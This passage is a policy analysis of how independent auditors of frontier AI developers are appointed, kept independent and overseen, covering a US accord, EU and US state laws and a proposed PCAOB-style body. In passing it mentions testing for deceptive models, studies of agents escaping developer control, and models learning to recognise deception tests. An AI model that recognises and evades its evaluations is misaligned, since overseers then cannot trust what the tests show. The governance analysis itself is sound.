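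*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies added in December, none of which is a deadline for the auditors to finish any work. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

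The order of these dates creates a risk of self-review. A company can hire its auditor a month before it must have the standards the auditor will check against. With the deadline close, the company might naturally ask the auditor to help write them, and the auditor would then check controls against standards it had helped write. Companies could avoid this by having someone else advise on the standards.

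The accord doesn't define "independent" or specify who may act as an auditor, what ties disqualify one, what the auditor must test or whether anyone outside the company will see the results. Desai warns that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary linked to Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN, argues that the accord needs rules for auditors, partly to protect careful firms from cheaper, less careful ones.

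Both critics have a commercial interest, because their firms, A-LIGN and Desai's Schellman, sell assurance. A-LIGN's *Patrick Sullivan* lists many kinds of certification, including ISO 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. Accreditation rules would give both firms an advantage over competitors without credentials, and perhaps over small research groups like Apollo Research, which know more about deceptive models than about certification. But the critics' complaint that the one-page accord contains no definition is easy to check, and the National Law Review makes it too. The critics' commercial interest matters more when they propose a definition.

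### What the laws require

Several governments have gone further than the accord, mostly in the last two years. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) surveys the American laws and bills. Many of these use the term "independent verification organisation" (IVO) for a reviewer that a government has approved.

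| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Must anyone have a review? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | In force | Yes, the largest online platforms and search engines, every year |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Published July 2025, voluntary | Companies that sign, with exceptions |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yes, large frontier developers, every year from 2028 |
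| Connecticut pilot | Enacted May 2026 | No |
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026 | No |
| California AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | No, but auditors must register from 2029 |
| FRONTIER Act (US Congress) | Introduced July 2026 | Yes, very large frontier developers, every six months |

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act shows how lawmakers can extend auditor rules to technology companies. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for a yearly audit of their compliance with the Act, including their duty to assess and reduce risks to the public. They must give the auditor access to data and premises, answer the auditor's questions, and not hamper or unduly influence the audit. If the auditor's opinion isn't positive, the company has a month to explain what it will do about the recommendations. It must later publish the report.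 It may remove confidential information from the published version, but must then send regulators the full report and explain the removals.

Under the independence clauses, the auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the matters under audit in the 12 months before the audit began, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result.

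These clauses would have mixed results for OpenAI's embedded reviewers. Goodfire could not supply tools for a training run while auditing that run. Apollo Research might pass even if OpenAI still uses the training the two developed together, because they published that study in September 2025 and OpenAI announced the new assessment 14 months later. The 12-month restriction after the audit is more useful because it stops a reviewer from using a lenient report to win a consulting contract.

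The code of practice helps developers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories promise to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similarly safe to one that has already gone through the process, or the company looks for qualified evaluators and can't find any. Companies could use the second exception to avoid outside testing by claiming that evaluators are scarce, but they have to search early, for example through a public call, which at least leaves a record of who applied.

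The Institute for Law and AI wrote that California's SB 813 had failed, and described a version that would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met an accredited body's standards. But Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker version on 9 September. Under the final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, a court may treat an audit as relevant to a lawsuit but not as conclusive. The law takes effect on 1 January, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, but the state has until 2028 to write the criteria for approving reviewers.

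| | Article 37 | EU code of practice | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Platform pays, and the fee can't depend on the result | No fixed rule on fees | Developer may pay market rates, and the fee can't depend on the result |
| Other services | None on the audited matters for 12 months before and after | No list of banned services | No list of banned services |
| Rotation | After ten years in a row | None | None |
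| Conflicts | None allowed with the platform or connected companies | Evaluator must be independent of the developer | Reviewer must identify and manage them, and not depend on the developer for operations or management |

SB 813's last clause could be stricter than it looks, because a reviewer that uses the developer's model, on free credits, to sort its transcripts arguably depends on the developer for its operations. The state agency will have to decide whether it does. The agency must also write procedures for suspending a reviewer over conflicts of interest, false statements or poor security. An approved reviewer has to report yearly on changes in its funding that bear on its independence, describe any redactions in that report and keep the unredacted version for five years. These rules start to form an enforcement system, but developers don't have to use an approved reviewer.

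AB 1405 adds a public register of AI auditors. Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the state can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* records a March draft that would have barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a recent employer. The official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) mentions neither waiting period. According to the summary, the bill forbids auditors to audit a company if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably impair their objectivity. It also forbids them to seek or accept a job with the client during the audit, so they could begin job talks once the audit ends.

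The register may also omit the reviews that matter most here. SB 813 defines a "covered AI audit" as one that tests controls a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, a voluntary study of whether agents could escape a developer's control might not qualify.

Connecticut's consumer protection department may approve up to five reviewers, who will assess AI systems against risk standards set by the state. A company that passes can use the result as evidence in court. Under the FRONTIER Act, the US Department of Commerce would license reviewers to check whether developers are reducing catastrophic risks. The Institute for Law and AI objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own reviewer under both schemes. The FRONTIER Act will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both houses pass it first. The draft it replaced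 would have protected reviewers from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Such protection lowers what DeAngelo calls *L*, the reviewer's loss when a cover-up comes to light, so lawmakers who revive the idea should raise the chance of detection to compensate.

The Illinois law is the only one of these American laws that will require frontier developers to accept an outside audit. Auditors must be competent and financially independent of the frontier companies. If the state interprets financial independence strictly, the rule would exclude anyone the developer pays, and somebody else would have to pay for the audit. A looser interpretation might exclude only firms in which a developer owns shares.

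### An overseer for AI reviewers

Kalkar and colleagues make one of the more detailed proposals for a body like the PCAOB. They argue that one is needed because a reviewer can't credibly certify its own staff or methods, or grant itself approved status. The body would decide which organisations qualify as reviewers, check their security, and judge whether requests for a developer's information are proportionate. A separate arbitrator would settle disputes over access, with decisions binding on both sides. If a developer contested a finding, a panel of other approved reviewers would re-examine the evidence.

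The company and the overseer would get the full report, and the public would get a structured statement of what the reviewer tested, found and couldn't establish. "Insufficient evidence" would count as a valid result, so a developer couldn't improve its outcome by withholding records. Kalkar and her co-authors work for organisations that promote or carry out AI evaluation, so they too might benefit from a larger market. But an arbitrator would fill a gap, for example by ruling on redactions like those Anthropic made to METR's study of its progress.

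The overseer would need to inspect finished reviews as well as grant approval. Inspectors could compare a reviewer's drafts from before and after the developer's comments, and check its accounts for undisclosed credits and donations. They could also check whether it gave private advice on the systems it assessed, and ask how often its reviewing model missed planted flaws. American auditors must keep their work papers for seven years so that inspectors can read them. AI reviewers would need a similar duty, and the law would have to override any contract that requires them to delete a developer's material or keep it from inspectors.

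Inspections would change the incentives in the earlier example of an auditor tempted to stay silent. Reporting the misstatement had an expected cost of $3.8 million, and a cover-up had a 20 per cent chance of coming to light, so silence was cheaper unless exposure would cost at least $19 million. Suppose inspectors open a quarter of all files at random and detect four out of five cover-ups in the files they open. The chance of exposure rises to 36 per cent (1 − 0.8 × 0.8), and the cost of exposure needed to deter silence falls to about $10.6 million. Inspecting a quarter of files is realistic for AI, because reviewers produce far fewer reports than audit firms do.

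However, a bad review is harder for inspectors to identify than a bad audit. Fathom, a non-profit that backed SB 813, points out in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that the same model can give different answers to the same question. An inspector who repeats a test and gets a different result therefore hasn't shown that the reviewer made a mistake. Inspectors would do better to check whether the reviewer ran enough trials and reported how much the results varied.

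Business groups argue that it is too early to oversee AI reviewers in this way. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that AB 1405 was "premature", Citizen Portal reports, because AI auditing has no objective standards and a register without them would breed distrust. She has a point about testing methods. If a regulator fixed today's tests for deception in law, reviewers might still have to run them after models had learned to recognise them. In financial auditing, parts of the "temporary" standards that the PCAOB adopted in 2003 are still in force. But the objection hardly applies to conflicts of interest, because an overseer can find out whether a lead reviewer owns shares in the developer without a mature science of AI evaluation. It could enforce rules on money, jobs and records first and leave the choice of tests to reviewers for now.

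An overseer with a few dozen reviewers to watch would need only a fraction of the PCAOB's 2025 budget of about $400 million. The burden on small reviewers is a more serious problem than the overseer's budget. If keeping the required records and hosting inspectors cost $500,000 a year, that would be half a per cent of a $100 million firm's budget and an eighth of a $4 million non-profit's. A levy on developers could cover the expense. States and the federal government should also accept one another's approvals, or a small group might have to qualify separately with California, Connecticut and the federal government. SB 813 already requires California's agency to avoid duplicate work where it can.

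The PCAOB has a weak record on enforcement. In 2019 the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counted 808 seriously defective audits by the Big Four that PCAOB inspectors had found over 16 years. The Board had brought 18 enforcement cases against those firms or their employees, with fines totaling $6.5 million. Inspections apparently improved audits anyway, perhaps because partners dislike a bad report even without a fine. An AI overseer might also have to rely on reviewers' dislike of bad reports, since suspending one of the few groups able to test for deception would leave developers with less scrutiny. The overseer could instead suspend a group from one kind of work, or make it repeat a faulty review under supervision.

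The overseer could also become too close to the people it oversees, because it would have to recruit from the same small pool of people as reviewers and developers. SB 813 requires California's working groups on standards to include engineers from competing AI companies, alongside safety experts. Their knowledge is necessary, but the overseer should make the final decisions itself. An overseer can also face pressure from politicians. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC, though the Senate dropped that provision.

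The PCAOB's own staff helped leak its inspection plans to KPMG. The firm hired a PCAOB inspector in 2015, and over the next two years he and others obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. KPMG staff altered some of their work before the inspectors arrived. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 for this and for cheating on training exams. In inspections of AI reviewers, a waiting period before inspectors can join a firm they inspect would reduce the risk of similar leaks. Choosing some of the files at random on the day of the inspection would also help, because those choices couldn't be leaked in advance.
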